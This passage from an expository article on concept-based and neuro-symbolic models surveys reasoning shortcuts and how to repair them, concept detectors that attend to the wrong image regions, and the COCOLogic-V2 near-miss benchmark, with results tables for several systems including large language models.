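The researchers therefore use a greedy repair. It finds a shortcut, picks an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended reading, and adds a constraint that ties that output to its correct name. It repeats this until no shortcut remains. They prove that this takes no more rounds than there were shortcuts at the start.

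They tested both programs on eight tasks from an existing benchmark suite. The last column shows how many names the greedy repair fixed when different outputs could share a name:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if all names must differ | Names fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
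| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The search took about half a second or less per task, but the researchers had simplified the last four tasks. They used only two to eight artificial examples for each and stopped counting readings at 10,000. Complete training data would rule out more readings.

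Each repair amounts to a concept label, such as "images of 2 must have the name 2". In MNIST-Half, one label for 2, 3 or 4 is enough because it determines the other two. But for Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the program had to fix every output, which left nothing for the rules to determine.

The two failures are puzzling. Any shortcut that remains after a round must agree with all the names fixed so far, so the next round always fixes a new name. Only the intended reading should therefore be left after 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, but the paper reports failure after 100 rounds. Its explanation for SDD-OIA, that each repair removes too few readings, doesn't resolve the contradiction.

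Takemura and colleagues also give bounds on how many labels a person must supply. With $r$ possible names and $k$ shortcuts, the person needs at least $\lceil\log_r(k+1)\rceil$ labels, and never more than the number of outputs on which the readings differ. For example, if the digits 0 to 3 have different names and the only sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight readings fit these sums. A label for 0 leaves two of them, and adding a label for 1 leaves only the intended one, so two labels are enough.

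Requiring all names to differ suits digits but would not suit many other concepts. For example, a bird's wing and tail can both be brown.

### More tasks, more labels

Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks. If MNIST-Half also included products, 2 × 3 = 6 would rule out the second false reading, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. The first false reading gets that product right, as 3 × 2 = 6, but 2 × 4 = 8 would rule it out because it gives 3 × 3 = 9. The second reading gives 4 × 2 = 8 there, so both products are needed to leave only the intended reading.

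Marconato and colleagues tested this idea on a similar task with three systems. DeepProbLog calculates the label from the concepts by probabilistic logic, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network for breaking the rules. The systems' F1 for the concepts was about 0% when they learned only sums, between 38% and 78% when they learned only products, and at least 98% when they learned both. This remedy requires a second task that depends on the same concepts.

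If there is no second task, developers can add concept labels or change the training objective. A reconstruction loss requires a decoder to redraw the picture from the concepts and some information about style, which discourages the network from giving two digits the same name. An entropy loss encourages the network to use all the names about equally often.

Marconato and colleagues compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The network can exchange even and odd digits and still get the sums right, because pairs such as 4 and 8 have the same sum as pairs such as 5 and 7. The table shows F1 for the concepts:

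| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Without any remedy, the systems had an F1 between 85% and 99% for the sums, although they named almost every digit wrongly. None of the remedies was enough on its own. Reconstruction probably failed because each digit still has its own name when the names are swapped, so the decoder can learn to redraw every digit. The search by Takemura and colleagues supports this explanation, since one of the 35 shortcuts remained when all names had to differ.

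Concept labels were the most useful remedy on real driving scenes from BDD-OIA, where the system had to choose among four actions using 21 concepts and a set of safety rules. Its concept F1 was 39.4% without any remedy, 48.1% with the entropy loss and 60.5% with concept labels. The labels also lowered action F1 from 71.4% to 68.2%. A detector trained only on the concept labels reached a concept F1 of 60.3%, so most of the remaining errors probably come from difficult pictures or poor labels. The labels for turning left, for instance, were often wrong.

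Marconato and colleagues concluded that there was no general method for avoiding reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a later introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding their risk.

### The right name for the wrong region

A detector trained with a label for every concept may still use the wrong part of the picture. If a bird's head and tail colours always occur together, the detector can identify the tail colour correctly from the head. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, say that a detector respects locality if it uses only the part of the picture that determines the concept. A failure of locality is separate from leakage, which concerns the information a concept value carries.

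*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) studied the fault with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the class was the type of poker hand. In one version of the data, a program drew the cards at random. In another, each class always had the same three cards, so the two and the four of hearts appeared only together.

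The concept detectors were at least 99.9% accurate on both versions. In the heat maps for random cards, usually 70% to 80% of the positive relevance lay on the correct card. The heat maps for fixed hands showed that most detectors relied on the wrong regions. A detector for the two of hearts could rely on the four of hearts and never make a mistake, so the problem was visible only in the heat map. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the exceptions.

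The same problem occurs with bird photographs, partly because researchers usually give all birds of a species the same concept labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), the heat map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three kinds of heat map for "leg colour" all missed the leg.

A single heat map can also be falsely reassuring. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found nearly the same map for a sparrow's brown upperparts, its striped breast and its short bill. Someone who saw only the breast map might think the detector had found the right region. To notice the problem, they would need to compare the maps for several concepts on the same picture.

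Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing heat-map methods may not suit concept detectors. Furby and colleagues' results with playing cards make it less likely that the methods alone are the problem, because a heat map found the right card when the training data allowed it. However, Furby and colleagues used a different heat-map method.

A more direct test is to cover parts of the picture. If a detector uses the part it is named after, covering that part should change its output a lot, and covering another part very little. On the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues found an average change of 0.113 when the named part was covered and 0.107 when another part was, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out. The difference was larger on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, where the average changes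 were 0.144 and 0.095.

Newer designs did not solve the problem on the birds. For ProbCBM, the changes were only 0.008 and 0.007, so its detectors hardly responded when any single part was removed, even the one they were supposed to describe.

Raman and colleagues found that a detector's output varied less between pictures in which its own concept was the same but others differed when training included more combinations of concepts. Specially calculated changes outside the relevant region could also alter a detector's output, and stopping training early, keeping the weights small or training on deliberately disturbed pictures did not solve this problem. Such changes are artificial, so their effect does not show that a detector relies on the wrong region in ordinary pictures.

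If a network predicts "tail colour" from the head, a rule against using tail colour removes information about the head. A person can see this error on a heat map, but a heat map would not reveal the false readings in MNIST-Half, because it can highlight exactly the right digit even when the network reads a 2 as a 3. To find that error, someone has to compare the concept names with a few labelled images.

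### Photographs that break one condition

A model can also have the right concepts and combine them by the wrong rule. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ten rules about the objects in COCO photographs. For instance, "Double Serving" requires exactly two of the three categories bottle, cup and pizza, and "Empty Seat" requires a couch or chair but no person. The models have to learn these rules from 25,000 labelled photographs.

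To find near-misses, the researchers list the ways to satisfy each rule, then change one condition in each way. One way to satisfy Double Serving is to have a bottle and a cup but no pizza. Either removing the cup or adding a pizza breaks the rule, because the picture then has only a bottle or all three items.

The table compares models that first detect objects and then predict whether each rule holds, either with a weighted sum or with a small network. ResNet-50 is an ordinary image network without concepts:

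| Source of concepts | Second stage | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Weighted sum | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| True object labels | Small network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Pretrained object detector | Weighted sum | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Pretrained object detector | Small network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| CLIP | Small network | 86.5% | 27.1% |
| None (ResNet-50) | – | 86.8% | 40.5% |

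Balanced accuracy is high because most pictures that break a rule are easy to reject, such as a street scene for Double Serving. On near-misses, every model without true object labels scored below the 50% expected from guessing. These models apparently learned which objects tend to go with a rule but not the exact condition.

Testing the second stage on the true concept labels helps to locate the fault. A weighted sum cannot express conditions such as "exactly two", and its accuracy on near-misses was only 44.1% even with the true labels. The small network can learn such conditions, but its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 48.5% when an object detector supplied the concepts. A person would therefore need to correct the second stage if it is a weighted sum, but the detector if it is the small network.

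The near-miss scores are limited because they average over the types of near-miss, and a few types have only three test pictures. Some near-misses are also not very close to satisfying the rule. For the rule "either a dog or a car", any photograph with neither counts as a near-miss. Steinmann and colleagues add that models may still use cues the near-misses do not isolate, such as water for a rule about people and surfboards.

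In a smaller version of the test, each model saw only 24 hand-picked photographs per rule. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%. A system that searches for a short logical program scored 72.3% when the smaller model Gemma 4 identified the objects, and 89.2% with true object labels. The general models also output their rules in words, so a person can check them. Claude's rule for traffic lights and vehicles was exactly right, but its rule for Double Serving described a related pattern and omitted the requirement of exactly two categories.
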